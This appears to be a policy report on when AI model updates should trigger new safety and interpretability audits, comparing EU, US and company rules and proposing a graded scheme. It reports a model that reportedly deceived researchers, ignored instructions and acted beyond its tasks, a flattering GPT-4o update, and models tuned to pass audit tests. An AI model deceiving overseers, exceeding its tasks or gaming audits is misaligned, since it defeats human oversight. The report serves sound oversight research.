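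If an audit takes longer than the time between releases, the team must either audit every version in turn and fall further and further behind, or skip some versions and never examine them. Either way, its reports never describe the newest model. Later versions may have inherited the problems the team finds, but it has to check each one again in those versions.

### Auditing before release

A company can avoid the uncovered days by finishing the audit before the release. If the final weights and everything else are ready, this delays the release by A days. Usually the company is already running other tests, so the extra delay is smaller. If those tests take 10 days and the audit takes 14, running them at the same time adds 4 days.

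A fixed delay doesn't have to reduce the number of releases. If a company starts developing the next version while auditors examine the current one, every release comes 14 days later, but the interval between releases remains 69 days. If development has to wait for the audit, the interval grows to 83 days and the company releases about 4.4 versions a year instead of 5.3. To a company racing a competitor, 14 days may still seem like a long delay. GPT-6 Sol's first upgrade came after a week, so a 14-day delay would have been twice as long as the original model had been on sale.

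OpenAI has accepted delays of this kind. Axios reported that it slowed GPT-6 Astra's release to add safety testing, after deciding that the model's hacking skills might reach the most serious level in its safety framework. It also dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Nothing in the account indicates that interpretability uncovered these behavioural problems. The case does show that a problem found before release can stop a model from reaching the public, when finding it later could only lead to a repair or withdrawal.

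An audit done before release has to examine the version that the company goes on to release. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that after early reviewers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and tasks abandoned too soon, OpenAI said it believed some of them had missed last-minute improvements. An auditor who had studied the same early version could not have been sure that any finding applied to the released model. The company can freeze the weights before the audit begins, or give the auditor time to compare the final version with the one examined.

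If an audit takes place during the first stage of a staged release, fewer people are exposed to an unexamined model. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited group of organisations, with wider access planned within days. But a few days is too short for much more than checks with existing tools.

### Is interpretability catching up?

The best-known case for optimism is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He hoped auditors could eventually examine a model for tendencies such as deception or a desire for power, much as a doctor uses a brain scan. He also worried that very capable AI might arrive before the methods were ready, and he called on other companies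 to assign more researchers to interpretability.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied to this kind of hope in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). His main objection is that researchers who find no deceptive mechanism can't rule out one that their tools missed, though they can use experiments to confirm one they do find. Nanda doubts that studying behaviour alone can provide high reliability either. He recommends combining interpretability with behavioural study and other safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses.

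Both have since described a more practical role for the field. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and his colleagues explained that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They now prefer problems where they can measure progress, and they try simple methods first. The probes Google uses to catch misuse of Gemini are an example of the tools this approach favours. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still argued that looking inside a model can reveal what it might do in situations nobody can test. He presented this as one defence alongside careful training, monitoring and public disclosure.

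The two men disagree mainly about reliability, and faster tools don't resolve that disagreement. Automated agents can realistically search a new version's internals within a 69-day interval, and probably within a few days if the tools carry over. But to detect most problems reliably, an audit needs a high, known success rate on flaws like those that real training produces. The published success rates come from planted flaws, and the best result for human teams is based on three successes on one model. This evidence better supports Nanda's caution, although the agent results are old enough that current systems might perform considerably better.

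Speed also affects reliability, because an auditor with less time can test fewer explanations. Researchers could measure this trade-off by repeating the blind auditing game with a mix of flawed and sound models, without telling the auditors which were which, and comparing the results after three days, two weeks and two months. Without the sound models, an agent that reported a hidden objective in every model would get a perfect score.

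## When do current rules and company policies require a new assessment?

Current rules mostly leave companies to decide whether a new version of a model needs a new audit. They call for a new assessment after a "material" or "substantial" change, but seldom define either word. Some give auditors access to a model's internals, but none of the rules described here clearly requires anyone to examine those internals again after an update.

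OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a useful test case. Most of the rules below were not in force then, so the question is what they would require now if a company released a similar update under the model's old name, making the model more flattering but no better at hacking or biology.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce the risks, but it sets no interval for repeating the work. Article 53 requires developers to keep their technical documentation up to date (*General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*), but a company can do that without repeating any tests. The rules have applied to new models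 since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. A company that signs must write a Model Report before releasing a model, explaining why the systemic risks are acceptable. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

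The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (what its tools and access let it do), for instance through further post-training. They also include a serious incident and a new discovery that casts doubt on the original tests. An assessment can therefore expire even if the weights stay the same.

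If the company deliberately changes a model and the change triggers an update to the report, it must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. It has to identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they are not. It may reuse any parts of the previous assessment that are "still appropriate". This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but it has the same weakness as every incremental audit, which is that somebody has to judge correctly which parts still hold.

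The company sends the new report to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, within five business days of approving it. The company can delay the report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim one first and the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The report includes a changelog with a version number and date. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

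The flattering update fits the Code's example of a material change to the model, because post-training changed one of the model's propensities. But the duty depends on what the company believes before the release. OpenAI expected its update to be fairly subtle, and most of its tests looked good. A developer in that position could conclude it had no grounds for a new assessment. It would have had grounds by the Sunday after the rollout, but the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" to finish an update prompted by such a discovery. OpenAI began restoring the old model the next day.

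The flattery would also have to affect a systemic risk. Every signatory has to consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and also look for other systemic risks. A company that had already identified damage to users' mental health as a systemic risk would probably have to reassess the model, while a company that had not could much more easily justify going ahead without a reassessment.

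The Code also requires a company to send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. The company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The longest of the five 2026 release intervals described earlier was 84 days, so a version will often have a successor before its first six-monthly report is due.

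A company can also skip the report if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can do most of the assessment on Opus. This is reasonable for risks that depend on capability, because a weaker model is usually less dangerous. It makes less sense for assessing a model's goals, because Sonnet and Haiku have their own weights, and a probe or dictionary built for Opus would need checking on each.

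### Does the Code ask for internal evidence?

The Code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations. Its examples of suitable methods include question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing and model organisms, but not interpretability. A company could use interpretability, and the AI Office could perhaps argue that the state of the art now includes it, but a company that tests only behaviour is following the Code's examples.

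The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code's appendix as requiring a company to give outside evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's activations, gradients (which show how small changes to the weights would affect the output) and logits (the scores from which it calculates token probabilities). That would be enough for much of an interpretability audit. But the company can do without outside evaluators if the model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if the company cannot find qualified ones after reasonable efforts.

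The Code provides for further outside research after a model's release, covering the most capable versions, their written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. API access can satisfy this provision, so researchers may never see the model's activations.

Abraham and Bucknall object that current rules apply mainly to a model's weights, while users deal with a larger system of prompts, filters and routers. This criticism is only partly true of the Code. Its safety chapter formally covers models, but its examples of material changes include extra tools, more computing power when answering and new uses within other products. A company that gave an assistant access to users' bank accounts might therefore have to reassess it even if the weights stayed the same. A new system prompt is harder to classify. OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2's reasoning time in January 2026 would not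 match the example about computing power, which covers only increases.

### When another company changes the model

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 contain one of the few numerical thresholds. A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It takes on a provider's duties for the modification. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning that used 1% of the original amount would reach only about 3% of the threshold.

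This threshold would not apply to the flattering update, however large, because the original developer made it. Under the guidelines, a developer's own later training is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's existing duties continue and the question is again whether the change is material.

Compute is also a poor measure of how far an audit still applies. Brief fine-tuning disrupted Shire and Kim's probes and made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, using a tiny fraction of the compute that pretraining takes. The compute threshold is better suited to deciding which company is responsible for a model than whether the model should be examined again. Abraham and Bucknall point out that it also does little to account for changes to the system around the weights.

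### How OpenAI has translated the Code

Companies turn these duties into their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of its safety framework under the Code. Its rules on updates are looser than the Code's in several places.

| | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a change through post-training | Capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially | Capabilities change materially |
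| Every six months | Send an updated report | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |
| Lighter tests between full assessments | Run them at trigger points defined in advance | May run them "from time to time", for instance when releasing an updated model |

The omission of "propensities" from OpenAI's wording matters most here, because the flattering update changes how the model tends to behave and leaves its abilities much as they were. That change would rule out the exception for an unchanged model under the Code, but not under OpenAI's wording. The framework's examples are not a complete list, and the full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may follow the Code more closely. Still, anyone who relied on the public version could not count on a new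 assessment.

OpenAI also defines systemic risk in terms of severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A model that gives slightly worse advice to hundreds of millions of people does not fit this definition well, even if the total harm is large. The closest category is harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. In April 2025, the company discovered the problem through monitoring after release.

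### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require those assessments to include evidence from the model's internals.

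It also does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose too, but it contains no explicit test for a substantial modification. Its passage on updating reports applies only to models covered by the EU Act.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to write that the company "may" retest a new snapshot instead of promising to retest every one, because the state could enforce the promise but would have little to enforce under the weaker wording.

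SB 53 would probably not have required anything for the flattering update. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as mass casualties from weapons or cyberattacks, and flattery does not obviously make these more likely. GPT-4o may also have fallen below the compute threshold, though OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train the model. If OpenAI had counted the update as substantial, it would have had to publish a report by the day of release, which would have given outsiders more information than the release notes did.

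New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It differs from California's law mainly in requiring faster reporting, as developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. That would help the state learn about a harmful update, but only after people had begun using it.

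At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The known terms concern how companies organise and control their work, so an auditor could confirm that a company has a procedure for approving updates without examining any particular snapshot. The January standards will matter more to interpretability if they specify which changes need a new examination and give auditors access to activations.

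### Reviews inside the companies

At least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Most of these frameworks grew out of concern about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. An update that only made the model more flattering would cross neither threshold.

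In August 2026 OpenAI conceded that its original framework, written mostly in 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a newer process with separate stages for research, staff use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026) describes the tests in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*.

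The first move takes a model out of isolation and lets staff use it for real work, where it has access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Before this move, OpenAI tests the model for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays recorded sessions of its coding agent, Codex, to measure how the model tends to behave. OpenAI also tests how easily people can monitor the model, which depends partly on whether bad intentions show up in its written reasoning.

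日本時事新聞 reports that before public release, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety evaluations and re-examines alerts from staff use. Outside testers examine the most capable models. All this evidence comes from what a model does or writes, not from its activations.

These reviews come closer than the capability thresholds to catching an update that makes a model flatter users, because they measure tendencies as well as abilities. But they apply when a model moves from one stage to the next, and retraining a model that is already public does not obviously count as such a move. OpenAI does assess some updates fully. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, a preparedness assessment and an evaluation of one form of deception. But GPT-6.2 was a named release, and the GPT-4o update was not. A company that decides which changes get a new version number may in effect also be deciding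 which ones get a new assessment.

A stricter trigger may be coming. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This would move the check from release to training, leaving more time for an audit. However, the guidelines are at an early stage, and retraining an older model to change how it behaves might not count as frontier training.

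OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations for the pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so its inclusion suggests that the assessments could use evidence from inside the models. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. A pilot also does not oblige OpenAI to invite the assessors back when it changes a model.

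Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both tried numerical triggers for new assessments. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment once a model's effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, reached four times that of the last model assessed, or once six months of fine-tuning improvements had accumulated. The February 2026 revision relies more on risk reports, published every three to six months. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed for a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

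The fine-tuning clauses are more useful for post-training because they cover small changes that add up, but they would still have allowed the April update. OpenAI was releasing a major update to GPT-4o about every ten weeks, so even under a three-month rule, some updates would have reached users between evaluations. The evaluations were also designed to detect dangerous capabilities. Google's September 2025 revision added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks, but an update would count only if it made a model dangerously good at changing people's beliefs, which is a different problem from telling people what they already want to hear.

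### An audit with an expiry date

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each group, then divides it by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results but does not have to reach any particular ratio.

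The rule is clear because anyone can compare the date of the audit with today's date, and no company has to admit that a change was material. But the audit stays valid for the full year even if the model is updated. If the tool's supplier retrained the model a week after the audit, and the selection rate for women fell to 20%, the true ratio would be 0.50 while the employer kept relying on 0.75 for another 51 weeks. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after 69 days, and at that pace a model could have five successors in those 51 weeks.

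Facchini adds that the duty falls on the wrong party when an employer buys access to a model. Accountability normally rests on the assumption that whoever has to explain a system also controls it, but here the supplier decides when the model changes. The employer could follow the law and still be unable to tell that its evidence was out of date.

The flattering update would not have triggered a new bias audit under this law, even if the model had been part of a hiring tool. The next annual audit would have detected a lasting effect on selection rates, but not the effect of a model that was back to normal within days. The audit does not use evidence about the model's internals, because its ratios depend only on the tool's results.

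### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more flexible rules for medical devices, including those that use AI. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let a manufacturer ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

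A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended modifications. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it against pass marks set in advance, and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. The manufacturer may need a new submission for a modification outside the plan, and cannot release a modification under the plan if it fails a test.

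Suppose a company makes software that detects broken bones in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed test set and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy images. A version that found 96% of fractures but raised false alarms on 12% of healthy images would fail. The company and the FDA would have agreed on these limits beforehand, so they wouldn't have to argue about whether the two extra percentage points were material.

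The FDA does not regulate ChatGPT as a medical device, but a similar plan for a chatbot might have stopped the April update in either of two ways. First, the plan could have set a limit on sycophancy, although OpenAI's launch process did not test for sycophancy at the time, so its plan might well have omitted the limit too. Second, if the plan's list of permitted modifications allowed only fresher data and adjustments to existing rewards, adding a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings would have required a new review, even though nobody had predicted the flattery.

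That advantage depends on keeping the list of permitted changes narrow. A plan that permitted any post-training "to improve helpfulness" would have covered the new reward too. A narrow list is easier to write for a fracture detector, which has one task and a known set of correct answers, than for a chatbot that people use for almost anything. A chatbot's plan could include internal tests alongside behavioural ones, but the FDA's arrangement does not specifically require them.

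European law partly adopts the same idea. Under the AI Act, when an AI system keeps learning in a high-risk use, such as hiring, changes that the provider described at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. For general-purpose models, the Code requires developers to describe in their Model Reports how they intend to develop a model over the next six months and how its capabilities and propensities may differ as a result. But the AI Office does not approve this forecast or set pass marks for it, and a developer that departs from it does not automatically have to assess the model again.

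## Which events should trigger a new interpretability audit?

Researchers have proposed replacing vague words such as "material" with specific events that would require a company to act. Most of them were thinking of tests of a model's behaviour, so their proposals need additions before anyone can use them to decide when to repeat an interpretability audit.

### Triggers for behavioural tests

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

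| Trigger | Events that would set it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores shift by more than a set amount, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a dangerous ability appears for the first time | Repeat the full evaluation under Article 55 of the EU AI Act |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold, for example in meaning or formatting | Update the documentation |
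| Component | The company changes a system prompt, filter, router, search system, tool, reasoning budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The proposal is practical because the most frequent events require the least of developers. Its weak point is the boundary between capability and drift. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model's answers enough for users to notice within days, so it would probably have set off the drift trigger. But there is little reason to think the update gave the model new abilities or made it refuse different requests, so OpenAI might have had to write better release notes but not repeat any safety evaluation.

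Facchini proposes running new audits when the model changes rather than on set dates. An organisation that relies on someone else's model would treat a retirement notice, a redirected model name or a changed fingerprint as a reason to audit again. Model providers would have to announce such changes and state in every response which model the user requested, which one answered, and the answering model's fingerprint. Auditors would also record their prompts and scoring rules, so that nobody mistakes a change in the measurement for a change in the model.

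A version record can still miss a change. In Facchini's bias study, the results for claude-fable-5-1 shifted within five weeks while the model name in the responses stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once and can't tell whether the shift was real or noise. If it was real, a rule based on the version record would not have triggered a new audit.

### Keeping a safety argument current

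*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review releases, post-training and serious incidents as they happen. Software would monitor the API continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade when one changed.

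An expiring certificate reverses the usual burden of proof. Today an audit's findings stay on record until somebody shows that they no longer hold, whereas a company whose certificate has expired loses the benefit of the findings until somebody confirms that they are still valid. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that no longer meets the conditions of its approval has to apply for an amendment. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI model should require a new certificate.

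A related question arises for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update them after deployment as a research question. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Under this template, the company shows that it followed its change procedure, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, and that its ongoing safety measurements stay within limits it set beforehand. It also records who approved the update.

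The template requires only that there be no *statistically significant* decline from the old version, so an update can pass because the test is too imprecise to detect a loss. Suppose a probe's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.87, and the margin of error on the difference is 0.04. The update passes because the fall is not significant, but the true loss could be as large as 0.07. A smaller test set makes passing even easier. Lee and colleagues use a better rule for a different situation, requiring evidence that any loss is smaller than an agreed margin. With a margin of 0.05, this update would fail until the auditor had tested more prompts.

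Auditors don't have to redo the whole audit after a change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method for autonomous systems that sorts the claims in a safety case into valid, invalid and uncertain. Only the invalid and uncertain claims become candidates for new evidence. Each has a label, written at the design stage, that estimates the cost of replacing its evidence.

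A safety case can also need revision when the system has not changed. For automated vehicles, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists road incidents, new standards and new laws among the reasons to revise a safety case. In interpretability, the equivalent is a discovery about the tools. When Minder and colleagues showed that the original crosscoder often listed shared concepts as new, any audit that relied on such a list deserved review, even if the company was still serving the same weights.

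*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that AI systems may change too fast for people to maintain these arguments by hand. People plainly couldn't keep up with a model that has a new snapshot every few hours, so software would have to do the routine checks.

### What to add for internal evidence

Behavioural triggers can miss changes that matter to an interpretability audit. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on data with a small share of bad advice, the "toxic persona" feature became more active while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. All three behavioural triggers might have missed this change. They can also go off needlessly, because a new system prompt may change thousands of answers while a dictionary of features fits as well as before.

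Lee and colleagues include interpretability in their catalogue of evidence, but for updates they list only test results, incident trends and approval records. To fill this gap, an auditor has to leave behind what others need to rerun the tests for each finding: the hash of the snapshot examined, the probe or dictionary and the snapshot it came from, a set of labelled prompts, and at least one intervention with its expected result.

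The toy model that decides whether to delete files shows why the kit should include the intervention. For a deletion without permission, a and b are both 1, so the original score of b − 2a is −1 and the model stops. Setting a to zero raises the score to 1, and the model deletes the files, which confirms that a was preventing the deletion. Once post-training has changed the −2 to −0.5, the score is 0.5 with a left alone and 1 with a set to zero. The model now deletes the files either way, so the auditor learns that the old finding no longer holds. A probe that reads a still works after the update, so it would not reveal this change.

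### A graded scheme

The following scheme is an illustration that combines these ideas. No company or regulator uses it.

| Event | Response | Old findings in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, filter, router or tools change, but the weight hash does not | Log the change and recheck claims about the whole product | Findings about the weights stand |
| The weight hash changes | Quick check of old probes, dictionary fit and interventions, within a day | Provisional |
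| The quick check fails, a comparison finds a difference related to goals, a serious incident occurs, or a tool turns out to be faulty | Targeted audit of the affected findings, over several days | Affected findings suspended |
| The company pretrains a new model, adds a reward signal, or completes a large reinforcement-learning run | Full audit before release | None carries over without a new check |
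| Six months have passed since the last full audit | Full audit | All expire |

The quick check needs pass/fail thresholds. Under one possible set, an update fails if a probe's AUC falls by more than 0.05, if its false-alarm rate more than doubles or falls by more than half, if the dictionary's unexplained variance rises by more than a tenth, or if an intervention no longer has its expected effect. The AUC limit comes from Duan's tests of old probes, and the other numerical limits are round numbers.

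Shire and Kim's results show roughly how often the probe rules would reject an update. Of the four updates they tested between chat releases, those of Qwen and Phi would pass. The Mistral update would fail because the probe's false-alarm rate fell too far, and the probe did miss many more harmful prompts. The Llama update would fail because false alarms more than doubled, though detection had not worsened. An auditor could probably fix the Llama probe in an hour by resetting its threshold, so a targeted audit should start with the simplest repair.

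A new reward signal triggers a full audit without a quick check first, because the quick check covers only what earlier auditors thought to measure. The same applies to a large reinforcement-learning run, but "large" needs to be defined so that a company can't avoid the audit by splitting the run into smaller ones. If the limit is a tenth of the compute used for reinforcement learning in the last fully audited version, it should apply to the total compute of all reinforcement-learning runs since that audit. Four runs of 3% each would then exceed the limit.

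The calendar limit is there because small changes can accumulate across versions. The quick check should catch many small changes that add up, since it compares each new version with the last fully audited one. But it may miss some kinds of change, and a full audit lets people look again without relying on the old list of questions. At the 2026 release pace, six months would cover roughly two to four versions of a leading model.

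The evidence for all these limits is thin, and Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative. A limit wastes auditors' time if it is too strict and gives false assurance if it is too loose. Companies could base the limits on data by running the quick check on model snapshots they have kept. If OpenAI still has the weights from before and after the April 2025 update, it could test whether the limits flag that update, as they should, and how often they needlessly flag its many ordinary updates.

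One bad update is not enough to estimate how many others the check would miss, so a company could also fully audit a random sample of the updates that passed. If 20 of these audits found nothing, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of passing updates had a problem that a full audit can find (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). That is a weak guarantee for 20 full audits, so several companies would benefit from pooling their results.

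### The GPT-4o update under this scheme

Before training the April 2025 update, OpenAI knew it was adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Under the scheme, adding that reward would have required a full audit, regardless of the A/B test results or how subtle the company expected the change to be. A 14-day audit starting when the model was ready would have delayed the start of the rollout from 24 April to 8 May.

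The reason for the audit would also have suggested testing what the model does when a truthful answer and a popular one differ. The auditors could have asked the model directly and measured a sycophancy direction in both versions, and they would probably have noticed the problem.

If OpenAI had described the new reward as an adjustment to an existing one, the changed hash would have triggered only a quick check, and the update might have passed because nobody had built a probe for sycophancy. Auditors therefore need to see the list of reward signals and their relative weighting, so that they don't have to rely on the company's description to decide whether a quick check is enough.

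OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the old model on Monday. A rule requiring a two-week audit before any change would have left people with the sycophantic model for another two weeks. The scheme avoids this delay for rollbacks because the restored weights have the same hash as before. If their last full audit has not expired, its findings apply again once someone confirms that the hashes match.

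A company can't always roll back, for instance when the old version has the same flaw. In an emergency, it could release new weights immediately and complete the audit within, say, 14 days, with the old findings suspended until then. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* is stricter about vehicles and says their safety argument should never be invalid while they are in service. But when a chatbot is already harming people, waiting for a complete safety argument can do more damage than a hurried repair.

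The exception would need a limit, because companies would be tempted to use it often. Shire and Kim found that even a brief safety patch can disrupt a safety probe. A reasonable condition is that a company that misses the deadline must return to an audited version or restrict the service.

### A change of filter

Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new safety classifier and unchanged weights. Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger would have required Anthropic to disclose the classifier, which it did anyway. Under the graded scheme, the weight hash would have matched, so the interpretability findings about Fable 5 would have remained valid. The classifier sent more coding requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so the auditor's only follow-up would have been to check whether that model also had a current audit, which anyone relying on the Fable 5 audit for coding work needed to know.

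A new system prompt calls for slightly more work than a new output filter. The prompt becomes part of every input, so it can change the activations that a probe reads and move the probe's false-alarm rate away from the target. Running 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new system prompt in front would show whether the probe's threshold needs resetting.

Some changes happen without the company's approval. In three incidents in 2025, users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X received a model with an altered system prompt. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A scheme that relies on the company to report changes would miss such cases at first. Automatically comparing separate hashes of the weights, system prompt, filters and router with an approved list could catch an unapproved edit within minutes and identify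 which part had changed.

### Eighty-eight false alarms a year

Outsiders who lack the hash have to rely on statistical tests of the model's answers. Suppose they test one endpoint every hour and accept a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. A year has 8,760 hours, so even if the model never changes they should expect

8,760 × 0.01 ≈ 88 false alarms.

Real changes are much rarer. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints with a far stricter threshold and found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If that were the true rate and the hourly test caught every change, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. An auditor who investigated each alarm for three days would spend 264 days a year on false alarms from a single endpoint. All 189 endpoints would produce more than 16,000 false alarms a year.

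Lowering the false-positive rate to about 0.01% per test would cut false alarms to roughly one a year for each endpoint, but the test would then miss more small changes. Chauvin and colleagues accepted that trade-off with their stricter threshold, and nobody knows how many changes they missed.

Another remedy is to repeat the test before acting. If two independent tests must both raise the alarm, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.01 × 0.01, which gives about 0.9 false alarms a year. The second test has to use fresh answers. Chauvin and colleagues compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the previous 24, so consecutive tests shared most of their data and would often be wrong together. Even fresh answers might not be fully independent, because a busy data centre could disturb the answers for several hours.

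The easiest remedy is to make the response to an alarm small. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their test to decide when to run a more thorough one. In the graded scheme, an outside alarm would lead only to a request that the company confirm its current hashes. Answering 88 such requests a year would take a few seconds of computer time.

The company also faces false alarms. A changed hash always means a changed file, but the quick check that follows involves many measurements. With 20 independent measurements and a 1% chance that each fails for no reason, 18% of harmless updates would fail at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). That rate is tolerable for a model with five updates a year, but Cursor's coding model, with a new snapshot about every five hours, would have more than 300 needless targeted audits a year. For a product like that, it makes more sense to check one snapshot a week against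 the last audited version and to require stronger evidence from each measurement.

### Tuning a model to pass

If a company knows which tests decide whether it needs an expensive audit, it has a reason to train its models to pass them. Abraham and Bucknall recommend changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret ones. They expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material. Auditors could also hide unique strings in the material, because a model that later reproduced one had probably been trained on it.

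Test prompts are harder to keep secret in an interpretability audit than in a behavioural one. A behavioural tester can send them through the public API among millions of others, but an interpretability auditor needs the activations, which usually means running the prompts on the company's machines. The auditor could bring the prompts and analysis code on a separate computer and take away only the results, but the company would have to agree to this.

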